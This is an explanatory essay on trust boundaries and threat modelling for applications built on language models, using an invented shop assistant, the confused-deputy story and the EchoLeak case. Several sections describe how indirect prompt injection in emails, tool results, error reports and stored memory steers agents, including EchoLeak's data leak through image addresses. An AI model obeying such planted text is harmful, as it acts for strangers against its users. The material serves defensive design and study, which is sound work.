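# Trust boundaries in application security when software reads untrusted text as instructions

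## What a trust boundary is and what changes when software reads text as instructions

Application security is the branch of computer security that deals with the programs an organisation writes or runs, such as a web shop, a payroll system or an email client. Much of the work involves trust boundaries, which are lines in a system where data or control passes between people, organisations or programs that the system's owner trusts to different degrees. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other.

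In the simplest case, a customer types a surname into a form on a shop's website, and the shop's program uses it to look up a record in a database. The program and the database belong to the shop, but anyone on the internet can type anything into the form, so the trust boundary lies between the visitor's browser and the program. If the programmer assumes the text will always be a surname and lets the program paste it unchecked into a database command, a visitor who types a fragment of database language may get the database to run it. Engineers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to query most databases.

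In the other standard case, control crosses the trust boundary. An installer on an office computer starts with the ordinary rights of the employee who opened it, which do not allow it to change system files. It requests administrator rights, and once the employee confirms, the same code can change almost anything on the machine. The operating system asks for confirmation at this point because the program is about to gain rights, even though no suspicious data has come in.

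The Software Engineering Institute's *The Myth of Trust*, part of a set of secure coding rules for Java, makes whoever deploys an application responsible for defining its trust boundaries. They can't be determined from the code alone, because a component can follow a policy about boundaries but can't establish how much trust any component deserves. The deployer has to write down how much to trust each component, and an auditor then checks the software against that policy.

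### The usual arrangement

Developers normally trust their own code once they have reviewed and tested it, and treat outside input as suspect until they have checked it. O'Reilly's *Untrusted Input*, a chapter from a book on secure design, classifies any input as untrusted unless it comes from code that developers can trust to provide well-formed data. Input is untrusted if a developer shouldn't trust it, even if she does. In an application that reads documents and messages, the important kind is untrusted text, which is text that someone without authority over the application could have written or changed.

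Validation at a trust boundary means checking input against a definition of what is acceptable before using it. For example, a date field accepts only dates, and a quantity field accepts only whole numbers up to some limit. The Software Engineering Institute requires the receiving program to validate incoming data unless the data is already fit for use.

This arrangement fails when programmers lose track of which data they have checked. MITRE gives the example of a program that copies a username from a web request into its session record, where it keeps facts about the current visitor, before checking that the visitor has logged in. Other code may later treat that name as verified. MITRE's catalogue defines this weakness as mixing trusted and untrusted data in the same data structure or structured message, a description that also fits language models.

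Because entrance checks sometimes fail, engineers put further layers behind them, a practice called defence in depth. Oman's definition, the most direct of the official ones collected in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, is several layers of security to guard against the failure of a single component. For the web form, the layers might be a rule on what a surname may contain, a database account that can read customer records but not delete them, and a backup. The layers should also fail for different reasons, because two filters that miss the same attacks are not much better than one.

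### The trusted computing base and least privilege

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a computer system's *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce its security policy. The TCB includes the core of the operating system, which keeps one user's files separate from another's, but not a word processor. "Trusted" here means only that the system's security depends on a component. Someone still has to inspect the component to find out whether it deserves that trust.

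The classic advice on building such mechanisms comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out the vocabulary that the field still uses. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. In an application, a principal may be a person, an organisation or a program acting for one. The paper grew out of work on Multics, an early system that many users shared. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), in 1974 Saltzer had listed five design principles from that experience. The 1975 paper has eight, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed the original page to a university security class.

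Three of the eight bear directly on what follows.

- **Economy of mechanism.** Keep the design small and simple. A mistake that opens an improper way in will not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper ways in. Someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, and that is practical only when there is not much of it.
- **Least privilege.** Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it also shortens the list of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.
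- **Complete mediation.** The system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request.

Authority here means what a principal, or a text written by that principal, is entitled to cause. The last requirement on the list fails in the next example, and again in applications built on language models.

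### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A system directory held a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The staff wanted to know which language features customers used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file in that directory and gave it permission to write files there. The directory also held the company's billing records.

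The compiler also let customers name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

The story has lasted because the obvious repairs, which Hardy goes through, work badly. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse the system directory, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler for every other sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff granted the licence, and to notice the problem they would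 have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the company that licensed it, and had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that is led to use them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

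Least privilege would have helped, since a licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing file. But the fault would have remained because, as Hardy points out, the statistics file needed protection too, and a customer could have named it instead. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, so that a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, though. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to an object. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

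### Context, agents and tool calls

In an invented example, a shop employee asks an assistant to handle the day's customer emails. The assistant reads them, searches the shop's help articles, looks up orders, sends replies and issues refunds. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model has no direct connection to the mailbox or the payment system. The shop's developer wrote ordinary software around the model, and that software carries out every action.

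That software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at once, and then runs a loop. At the start, the context contains the developer's instructions (the tone of replies, the limit on refunds), a description of each available tool, and the employee's request.

1. The model produces a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software perform an action. It names the tool and supplies the details, for instance "fetch today's unread emails".
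2. The software reads the request, finds the matching function in its own code and runs it, using the shop's credentials for the mailbox.
3. The software adds the result, in this case the full text of the emails, to the context and passes the whole of it to the model again.
4. The model produces another tool call, perhaps to look up an order or pay a refund, or else a final answer, which ends the loop.

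An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines agentic computing as calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf.

After the third step, the context contains the developer's rules, the employee's request and messages from anyone who chose to write to the shop. MITRE lists this kind of mixing as a weakness, but here the product depends on it. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are more text in the same context, and how the model treats them depends on its training. The Software Engineering Institute singles out components that interpret commands, such as databases and script engines, as a special concern whenever outside text reaches them, and language models belong in the same category.

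The model may also end up inside the trusted computing base. If only the model's tendency to follow the developer's rules stops a customer's email from triggering an improper refund, the shop's refund policy depends on the model. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running anything stored in a region marked as data. Nobody would build on a no-execute bit that worked only most of the time. If a model refuses improper requests in 99% of cases, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%, and the same context can produce different outputs on different runs. They consider it "perhaps impossible" to build provable defences on such a base. They also describe a growing line of work that treats the model as an untrusted component and enforces the rules in the software around it.

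### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text without authority that makes a model act against the intentions of its developer or user. It is direct when somebody types the text to the model, as a visitor could if the shop put its assistant behind a public chat window. It is indirect when the text arrives in material that the model retrieves. For example, the model might act on a sentence in an email to the shop as if the employee had written it, and issue a refund for goods that nobody returned. The employee didn't ask for the refund and may never open the email. The shop had assumed that the model would only answer customers' messages, not follow instructions in them.

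Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had published examples of the attack on Twitter using GPT-3, a language model that developers could pay to use in their own software. He asked the model to translate a passage that contained an instruction of its own, and the model followed that instruction. It did so again when he added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. Willison explained that this mattered because developers were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed, much as carelessly written programs build database commands. Within days, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) made the same comparison, noting that many exploits depend on getting a system to treat a user's data as instructions.

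Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped for a model that would also accept instructions and data separately. One GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the two, but text in the data field could still redirect it. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the time.

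Part of the difficulty is that agents are supposed to take direction from what they read. Tool documentation, for example, should change an agent's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker, which finds that the entry depends on another and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. In the shop, a help article stating that returns of sale items earn store credit should change what the assistant does, but a customer's email making the same claim should not, even though both reach the model as text returned by a tool call.

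The assistant is therefore in the compiler's position. It has the shop's authority to pay refunds, but it works on text from people who lack that authority. Hardy's compiler used its two sources of authority in separate parts of its code, so a programmer could specify which one to use in each part. The assistant's problem is harder because there is no dependable record of which sentence in the context prompted a model's tool call.

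A harmful command can come from a stranger's text even when every program involved, from the mail software to the model, is genuine and unaltered.

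## Mapping where untrusted text enters an application

Even a complete list of the shop's programs would therefore not show where the danger comes in. The shop also needs a map of the texts that reach the model, showing who could have written each one and what the assistant can do after reading it. Engineers draw such maps in threat modelling, a methodical review of a system's design to find security problems before an attacker does. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* dates that company's documented methods to 1999. These methods still work for an application that uses a language model, provided that nobody mistakes a stranger's text for the application owner's own data.

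### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

The usual map is a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes a version with five kinds of symbol: rectangles for the people and outside systems at the edges, circles for running programs, parallel lines for stored data, arrows for data in motion, and dotted lines for trust boundaries. In the shop's diagram, the customer, employee and payment company are rectangles, the agent's software and the model are circles, and the mailbox, help articles and order database are parallel lines.

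The analyst then checks the drawing for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Spoofing is posing as someone else, for example by writing to the shop under a customer's name. Tampering is changing data without permission. Repudiation is doing something and plausibly denying it later, and information disclosure is exposing data to people who shouldn't have it. Denial of service is making a system unavailable, and elevation of privilege is gaining rights that nobody granted. Hernan and colleagues check programs for all six. They check arrows and stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and people and outside systems for spoofing and repudiation.

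They admit that this proves nothing about the whole system. Threats often appear only when somebody joins two systems and so breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

Adding a language model to a mailbox is an example. Suppose the shop's developer draws a single trust boundary, between the internet and the shop's own servers. Emails cross it on their way into the mailbox, where a filter scans them for viruses. The mailbox is inside the boundary, so the flow from it to the assistant counts as internal. Hernan and colleagues describe two attitudes to internal flows. A strict theorist would not worry about them, since the owner trusts everything inside the boundary, while a practitioner would say that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathise with both and suggest matching effort to exposure, which gives an internal flow low priority.

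Checking the data flow from the mailbox to the assistant against STRIDE may not help. The analyst asks whether someone could alter the emails along the way, and the correct answer may be no. The email arrives exactly as the customer wrote it, and the customer was entitled to send it. The threat is elevation of privilege in the program that reads the email, and the analyst will find it only if she knows that the wording of a message can steer that program. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating the step that assembles the context as a security boundary.

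### The procedure

The map takes five steps.

1. Draw the data flows of the running system, including everything the software adds to the context and everything that leaves once the model has produced its output.
2. List the principals. In the shop they are the developer, the employee, the support staff who write help articles, the payment company, any outside supplier of a tool, and each customer separately, because one customer has no rights over another's order.
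3. Mark a boundary wherever text passes between principals whom the shop trusts to different degrees, even if both ends of the arrow are on the same server.
4. For every text that reaches the model, ask who could have written or changed it. Follow it back through each store until the trail ends at a person or an organisation.
5. Next to each text, write down what its possible writers are entitled to cause and which actions the assistant can take after reading it.

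In the fourth step, the analyst identifies who writes to each store, because the location of a text reveals little about its source. A mailbox on the shop's own server, for example, holds mostly text from strangers. In the older method, Hernan and colleagues already call for a named user who reads or writes every store, and applying that rule to the mailbox identifies the customer.

The fifth step separates permission to write text from authority to give instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a personal assistant compared three products for a user. The seller of one product controlled only some of the text attached to it, and could not see the user's data or change the product facts, the assistant's tools or its permissions. GPT-5 played the assistant and six models played the users. When the text contained injected directions,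 the simulated users chose the seller's product more often in all 18 combinations of user model and test environment, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. Real people may be harder to steer than simulated ones. Still, the seller was entitled to publish the text, and Wang and colleagues write that this "does not imply authority to direct the user's agent". The result is also a reason to include advice in the list of actions, because an employee may approve a refund on the assistant's recommendation.

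### Texts that look internal

Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, lists web pages, emails, shared documents and tool results as places where injected text can arrive, and notes that a plain text file can carry an injection. Developers tend to treat these and several other channels as internal, for different reasons.

- Emails are in the company's own mailbox, behind its login and its spam filter. But the filter looks for junk and malware, and a polite message containing instructions is neither.
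- Web pages come back from a search that the agent ran, so they seem to be a product of the developer's own code. A page can contain text that human readers don't see, and a reputable site may publish comments from anyone.
- Documents often carry the name of the colleague who uploaded them, though a supplier or a job applicant may have written them.
- Issue titles head the entries in a software project's list of bugs and requests. Developers think of them as labels, like file names, but on a public project outsiders can usually write them.
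- Error messages seem to come from the program itself. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports on a popular error-tracking service that accepts reports from outside, which coding agents then read as the service's own guidance. The security company Tenet claimed an 85% success rate in tests against more than 100 real targets. Tenet specialises in securing agents, so it has an interest in the figure.
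- Tool descriptions arrive with a tool that the developer chose, and they read like documentation. The tool's supplier writes them. Microsoft (2025) warned developers that a tool may also change after a user has approved it.
- Tool results pass through a function that the developer wrote and come back neatly divided into named fields. The names don't reveal who filled the fields in. An order record, for instance, may include a delivery note that the customer typed.
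- Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, are in the project folder beside the code, and the agent loads them as guidance on purpose. Anyone who can change the folder can change the guidance, and some people publish malicious instruction files. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, lists the belief that text in a project's folder is safe to follow among the common misunderstandings.
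- Stored memory consists of notes that an assistant keeps between conversations. When it reads them back, they look like the user's own preferences. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most of the companies hid them behind a button that offered to summarise a page. The researchers counted attempts, and how well these worked varied from one assistant to another.

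### The shop's map

In the shop, any text in the context can influence every later tool call, so the text in each row of the table below could lead to a call to any of the tools. The last column gives an example of an action that the text could cause but its writer has no authority to take.

| Text | Who could have written or changed it | What the writer is entitled to cause | Action within reach |
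|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The developer; anyone else who can edit the assistant's settings | Set the rules for replies and refunds | If an intruder edits them, refunds without a limit |
| Employee's request | The employee; anyone whose text the employee pastes in | Have the day's emails dealt with under those rules | A refund that the rules forbid |
| Customer's email | Anyone who can send email; authors of any text the sender forwards | Get an answer; have the shop consider a refund on the sender's own order | A refund on someone else's order |
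| Help article | Support staff; anyone else with access to the editor | State the shop's policy | Wrong refunds to every customer the article covers |
| Order record, purchase details | The shop's order software | Establish what the customer bought and paid | A refund of the wrong amount, if the record is wrong |
| Order record, delivery note | The customer | Tell the courier where to leave the parcel | A reply containing another customer's address |
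| Tool description | The developer or the tool's supplier | Explain what the tool does and what details it needs | Customer details sent to the supplier |
| Message from the payment company | The payment company; the customer, if the message repeats a reference the customer chose | Report whether a payment succeeded | A second refund for the same order |

The order record takes two rows because two principals write it. A single row headed "order database: internal" would have hidden that the customer writes part of the record. Few people write the help articles, but the assistant consults them every day, so one altered sentence can do more damage than one bad email.

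### When a stranger's email contains a legitimate request

The customer's email is the hardest row to fill in, because anyone could have written it, but the shop built the assistant to act on such emails. If emails had no authority, the assistant would have to ignore a customer whose kettle arrived broken. Giving them the employee's authority would let that customer get refunds on her neighbours' orders.

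The shop can avoid both by defining the authority narrowly. A customer is entitled to have the shop consider a refund on her own order under its returns policy. The facts that decide the refund have to come from texts whose writers have authority over those facts. The order record shows what she paid and when, the help article states whether broken goods qualify, and the payment company identifies which card to credit. Her email can supply an order number and a reason, but it can't set the amount, send the money to another account, make an exception to the policy or affect how the assistant handles the next email.

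The shop also needs to check that an email about an order comes from the customer who placed it. A sender's address does not prove who wrote a message, which is why STRIDE includes spoofing, and somebody else may know the order number. A genuine customer may also forward a message from a courier, and her rights over her order don't extend to the courier's text. When the software can't tell the parts of an email apart, the map should record the least trusted person who could have written any of it. The shop can then reduce the assistant's permissions to match that level of trust.

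### Pairing sources with dangerous actions

Some rows are more urgent than others. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* uses source-sink analysis, an established method in security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A stranger's email does little harm if the assistant can only sort messages into folders, and a refund tool is no riskier than an ordinary payment form if only the employee can operate it. The shop should look first at rows that combine a stranger's text with an action it can't take back. UT Austin's slides make a similar distinction between a changed file, which a programmer can restore, and a disclosure, which no one can undo.

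Some sinks are easy to miss because they don't look like actions. Microsoft's account of its defences gives four ways for data to leave an application:

- The model's answer can include an image whose web address contains the data, and the browser requests that address automatically in order to display the image.
- The answer can include a link of the same kind, which the user has to click.
- A tool can write the data somewhere an outsider can read it.
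- An outsider can learn something just by observing whether a tool call happened.

A developer who lists only the tools will miss the images and links. In the shop, the list would omit anything the employee's screen loads while showing the assistant's summary of the day.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant for office workers, answers an employee's question by searching the emails, files and chats that the employee can open and adding what it finds to the context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email from outside could enter the context this way and make Copilot leak material from these sources without the employee clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of vulnerabilities, rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed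 the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of how an outsider's email could make Copilot leak internal data. Only employees could type into Copilot, but an outsider could email one of them. When the employee later asked Copilot about ordinary business, its search could bring that email into the context alongside internal documents. The model followed the instructions in the email and put internal data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it requested the image.

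*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes Microsoft's safeguards along this path, each of which rested on an assumption that failed. A filter on incoming text was supposed to recognise injected instructions, but it missed an email that seemed to address its human reader. A filter on the answers was supposed to remove outside links, but it didn't recognise every way of writing one. The browser would load images only from approved domains, which assumed that requests to those domains would end there, but one approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request. Microsoft's controls did not cover the connection from that service to the rest of the internet. A map that includes this connection shows an unbroken path from anyone who can send an email, through the company's files, to a server of the sender's choice.

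The researchers demonstrated the attack but did not find criminals using it, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Willison (2025), in a short note with the same title as Ravia's, had already seen the pattern in a dozen products, so Reddy and Gujral understate the earlier evidence when they write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three, but the shop can't rely on the trifecta as its only test. The trifecta describes leaks, and an improper refund needs neither private data nor a way to send it out.

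A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that let an outsider obtain data from the same product. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a blog post, reports that the instruction arrived in a specially made search link instead of a document. If so, a reviewer who added every email and file to the map after EchoLeak would still have missed this entry point, because text from such a link looks like the employee's own request.

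### How a reviewer recognises an incomplete map

Many gaps are visible on the drawing itself. If an arrow leaves a store and none enters it, the map doesn't show who writes there, and Hernan and colleagues warn against such "magic" sources of data. Stored memory is often drawn this way, with an arrow for the assistant reading its notes but none for the conversations they came from. Listing the writer as "internal" or "the system" leaves a similar gap, because the system may only be passing on what a person typed. A single arrow labelled "prompt" is also suspect, since it may combine eight texts by eight different writers.

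The map of outgoing data should include whatever the browser or mail program does to display the model's answer. It should also have arrows leading out of any approved destination that can pass data on.

A map can pass these checks and still not match the running system. In its guidance on AI risk, Microsoft asks teams to model the system as it operates, rather than the simplified version in the design documents. To test the map, the reviewer can take the full contexts that the software logged on an ordinary day and match each passage to a row in the table. A passage without a row came through a channel missing from the map. She can check outgoing requests the same way, using the network logs.

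To check channels that the shop seldom uses, the person mapping the assistant's inputs can put a harmless made-up word in a test order's delivery note and search the logs for it. If the word appears in the context for a different customer's email, the assistant has carried text from one customer's order into another's case, and that path needs its own arrow on the map.

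## Validating input before a program or a model reads it

Once the map shows where text enters, the shop can decide what to accept at each entry point. Engineers can reliably check what ordinary programs read, and they can stop outside text from ever becoming part of a database command. Both methods depend on an exact definition of acceptable input or of a command, and nobody has such a definition for the text of an email that a language model reads.

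### The classical procedure

Suppose the shop's website has a returns form with fields for an order number, a quantity and a surname. The program that receives the form handles each field in four steps.

1. Convert the input to one standard form. The same text can arrive in several encodings: "%2F" in a web address means a slash, and "é" may be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The program decodes the text before checking it. Otherwise a later component may decode it and get something that the check never saw.
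2. Check type, length and range. The quantity must be a whole number, at least 1 and no more than the customer bought.
3. Accept only what fits a definition of good input. If order numbers have exactly eight digits, the program refuses everything else. It also doesn't try to repair bad input, because deleting a forbidden sequence can join the text on either side into a new one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers in computer security, likewise recommends rejecting input that fails explicit criteria over cleaning it by guesswork.
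4. Encode the value for its destination. The surname O'Brien passes every check, but in SQL an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text. On a web page the apostrophe is usually harmless, while a "<" can start a formatting command. The right encoding depends on where the value is going, so this step comes last.

### Why a parameterised query works

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because a programmer has to remember it for every database command. A parameterised query avoids the problem by sending the command and the value separately.

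1. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`.
2. The database parses the command, which means that it works out the structure according to the grammar of SQL. It now has a fixed plan: take one table and compare one column with a value that has yet to arrive.
3. The program sends the value, "O'Brien".
4. The database puts the value in the empty place as a single piece of text and compares it with each surname. It does not parse the value as SQL.

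With a prepared statement, the database parses the command before it receives the visitor's input, so a fragment of SQL typed in place of a surname can't change the command's structure. The database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to recognise the fragment as hostile, so the method also works against attacks she has never thought of.

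An auditor should still check for three problems with parameterised queries. First, a placeholder can stand only for a value, so if visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program has to pick the column name from a fixed list. Second, some libraries only imitate parameterised queries by encoding the value and pasting it into the command, so they again rely on correct encoding. Third, another program may later read the stored surname and paste it into its own command.

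### Input as a language

Language-theoretic security, a school of thought in computer security, extends this idea to all input. It treats the acceptable inputs to a program as a formal language, defined by a grammar. The program first runs a recogniser, which is code that checks whether the whole input conforms to the grammar, and the rest of the code handles only input that passes. Without a recogniser, programmers tend to scatter checks through the code, and the program may act on the first half of a message before it finds a fault in the second.

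The grammar should be as simple as the job allows. For some very expressive grammars, no recogniser can give the right answer for every input. A complicated grammar also makes it more likely that two components will read the same message differently.

An order number has a simple grammar, and so does the outer format of an email, with its headers, body and attachments. The text in the body is harder to validate, because any grammar loose enough to accept every reasonable customer complaint would also accept a sentence addressed to the model.

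*Structured Prompt Language* (2026) describes a language for writing scripts that assemble a model's context, and it applies the language's grammar as close to the model as possible. A translation step turns the user's free text into a script, and a parser rejects any script that does not conform to the grammar. The paper claims only to reduce the attack surface. Documents that the script retrieves can still contain hostile instructions. The paper suggests cleaning these documents in a separate step but offers no grammar for that step.

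### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre advises the country's organisations on computer security. On 8 December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers should stop expecting an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models.

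1. SQL injection and several other well-known attacks have the same cause. A system receives data and handles it as instructions. Another example is the buffer overflow, in which overlong input spills into parts of a program's memory where it doesn't belong.
2. In those systems, the machine processes data and instructions differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. Parameterised queries do this for databases.
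3. A language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far.
4. Developers try to detect injections, train models to put instructions above data, or mark which text is data. All of these lay a distinction over a technology that doesn't have one.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. A model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, and designers should work on reducing the likelihood and the damage of an attack.

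He says there is a good chance, though no certainty, that the conclusion is right. He is worried partly because of the history of SQL injection, which was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, because most websites had come to use databases before their developers protected them. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to everything because they believe a familiar fix will work.

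The claim that older systems process data and instructions differently is weakest for buffer overflows. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory. Engineers added the separation later, through measures such as the no-execute bit, which AMD introduced in its processors in 2003. Attackers found ways around each measure, and containing the problem took about three decades. A technology can therefore acquire a separation it did not start with, but this precedent gives little reason to expect one in time for a product launching this year.

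Pant and colleagues, who are independent researchers, also give the claim about models a mathematical form. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and "refund" gets the same numbers in the developer's rules as in a customer's email. Imagine an observer who sees only a representation inside the model and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

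½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. It is 0 if both produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible observer is wrong 5% of the time. For single tokens the overlap is large: in the vocabularies of three models, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens found in developers' instructions also appeared in users' messages.

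Before a model chooses an action, its later layers combine each token with the surrounding text, which gives more clues about the source than the token alone. Pant and colleagues assume that the representations in those layers overlap. They support this assumption with measurements on one small model, but the measurements compare averages over whole texts, so they don't establish an overlap at the point where a model selects a tool.

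The other half of their proof requires a model's important decisions, such as whether to call a tool, to stay the same when someone rewords the untrusted text without changing its meaning. Developers can train on only finitely many of the endless possible wordings, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. That is correct, but one step of the proof then wrongly concludes that the model does fail on some rewording. The property is also an odd stand-in for safety from injection, since a model that obeyed a stranger's demands in every wording would satisfy it. The proof supports the view that nobody can certify a model by training and testing it on examples, but it doesn't show that an attack on a particular model must succeed.

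### Building the separation into the model

One reply to the centre's argument is to change the model so that it does receive two kinds of input. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small change to the embeddings. The software around the model marks each token as instruction or data according to its source. For data tokens, the model rotates each pair of numbers in the embedding by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "refund" is then represented differently in the developer's rules and the customer's email, starting from the first layer.

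A customer can forge a written label, because it is only more text, but she can't forge the rotation, which the software applies after she has sent her text. Genuine labels have a weakness too, because models identify the speaker more by how a text sounds than by its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

*ASIDE* gives a model a way to tell data from instructions, and Pant and colleagues count it among the designs their theorem does not cover. But it protects models less reliably than parameterised queries protect databases. Attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and only from 45% to 36% on another. A database fixes the structure of a command before the value arrives. In *ASIDE*, the software reliably marks which tokens are data by rotating them, but the model may still act on them because it has to learn from training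 how to treat rotated tokens, and its later layers still mix instructions with data.

*Prompt Fencing* (2025) has the same gap. It proposes cryptographic marks on the trusted parts of a context, so that no outsider can forge or alter them, and claims a "verifiable, unforgeable guarantee". Because the method is meant to work with existing, unmodified models, the guarantee covers only the marks, and whether a model follows them is as uncertain as before.

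Pant and colleagues mention stricter designs, including models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts with a narrow connection between them, and models in which untrusted text cannot reach the parts that choose actions. A stricter barrier makes the model less able to use what it reads. For example, an assistant that can't take anything from a customer's email can't answer it. They also mention leaving decisions about tools to software outside the model, which is the only one of these options open to a company that rents its model from another.

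### Whether an imperfect separation is worth having

Another reply is that the separation will stay imperfect but that this doesn't matter much, since spam filters also make mistakes and companies still use them. David C partly agrees, since he recommends marking data sections to make attacks harder.

Attackers can try more than once. If a model resists 99% of injected instructions and each attempt is independent, someone who sends a hundred differently worded emails has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice, attempts are not independent. The chance is higher if the attacker learns from each failure and lower if the emails all resemble each other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that making the model deterministic does not help, because the attacker can change the input.

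Whether 99% is good enough depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If the worst outcome is an improper £20 refund, making it rare may keep losses to a level the shop can absorb, as it absorbs some shoplifting, but even one leak of every customer's address is unacceptable. David C suggests that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

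David C's phrase "inherently confusable" applies to the model, which is only one part of an application. Hardy's compiler was also easy to confuse, but Tymshare's repair worked because the operating system checked each file against the authority that the compiler named for it. The software around a model can also check actions, and he prioritizes such fixed limits over attempts to keep hostile text out.

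### When a text is supposed to contain instructions

All of this assumes that somebody has already sorted the text into instructions and data. Researchers usually test models against the rule that they should never obey instructions in the data. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) defines its objective as a model that ignores any instruction injected into the data portion of its input. Zverev and colleagues measure separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either part of the input. A model scores well if it follows that instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. They assume that the software knows in advance which part is which, and they give the content of emails as an example of text that is always data.

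The rule works fairly well for the shop's emails. "Please refund my kettle" is phrased as an instruction, but the assistant can treat it as a fact about what the customer wants. The employee's request and the returns policy then determine what happens.

The rule works badly when the user asks an agent to follow a document. Suppose the employee buys a label printer and tells the assistant to "follow the setup guide" on the manufacturer's website. The guide explains how to choose a label size and print a test page. The assistant could describe these steps but not carry them out. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the rule too restrictive for many tasks.

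According to the same paper, text can also do harm when the model follows no instructions in it. If a customer emails somebody else's order number and the assistant copies it into a refund, the assistant refunds the wrong order even though it treated the email purely as data.

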